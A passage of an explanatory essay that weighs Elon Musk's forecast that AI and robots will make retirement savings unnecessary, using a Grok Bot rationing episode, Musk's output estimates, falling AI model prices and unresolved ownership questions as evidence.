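Musk could reasonably answer that a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence about the distant future. The Russian security site SecurityLab, in *Маск похоронил накопления на пенсию* (2026), gave 2036 as the date by which money would lose its importance. If the cost of an agent's work halved every year until then, a job that costs $1.23 today would cost about a tenth of a cent. SpaceX would still have had too few chips, or too little revenue, in November 2026. Musk's two statements are therefore compatible, and the joke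 works only because he made them so close together.

Where Musk expects the abundance to come from also weakens the comparison. 新智元's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！* reports that, in an October conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, he estimated that superintelligence confined to computers would increase the world's output by at most 20–30%, or around $30 trillion a year. He expected nearly all of the rest to come from robots, which he thought could make the economy a million times larger. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would increase output by 20–30% in six to nine years, and people still save for retirement when they expect such growth. The forecast therefore depends mostly on robots, and Grok Bot's costs are not evidence about them.

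Grok Bot was good enough to attract 800,000 paid weekly users, and SpaceX still had to ration it. This is evidence against a simpler version of the abundance idea, in which people get all the AI work they want as soon as the AI is good enough.

Better evidence would come from tracking what the same work costs over several years. Recent prices are encouraging. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, costs 40% less to run than Opus 5, released two months earlier. In November the company launched Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, at $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. These are prices, not costs, but it would be hard to keep lowering prices for ten years if costs did not fall too.

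Cheap tokens alone would not make savings pointless, because retired people spend most of their money on things like housing, food and care. The forecast would also require robots to make those cheap, and enough land and energy that their prices didn't cancel out the gains. Falling rents and care costs in places with many robots would be much stronger evidence for it than a larger Grok Bot allowance.

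People would also need a share of the output. Pavithran notes that it is unclear who would own the machines, how governments would fund a universal high income, and how they would decide how much to pay. A retired person with no savings would depend entirely on how these questions were settled. People who save and turn out not to need the money will have given up some spending, but those who follow Musk's advice will have nothing to live on if his prediction is wrong or twenty years too early.
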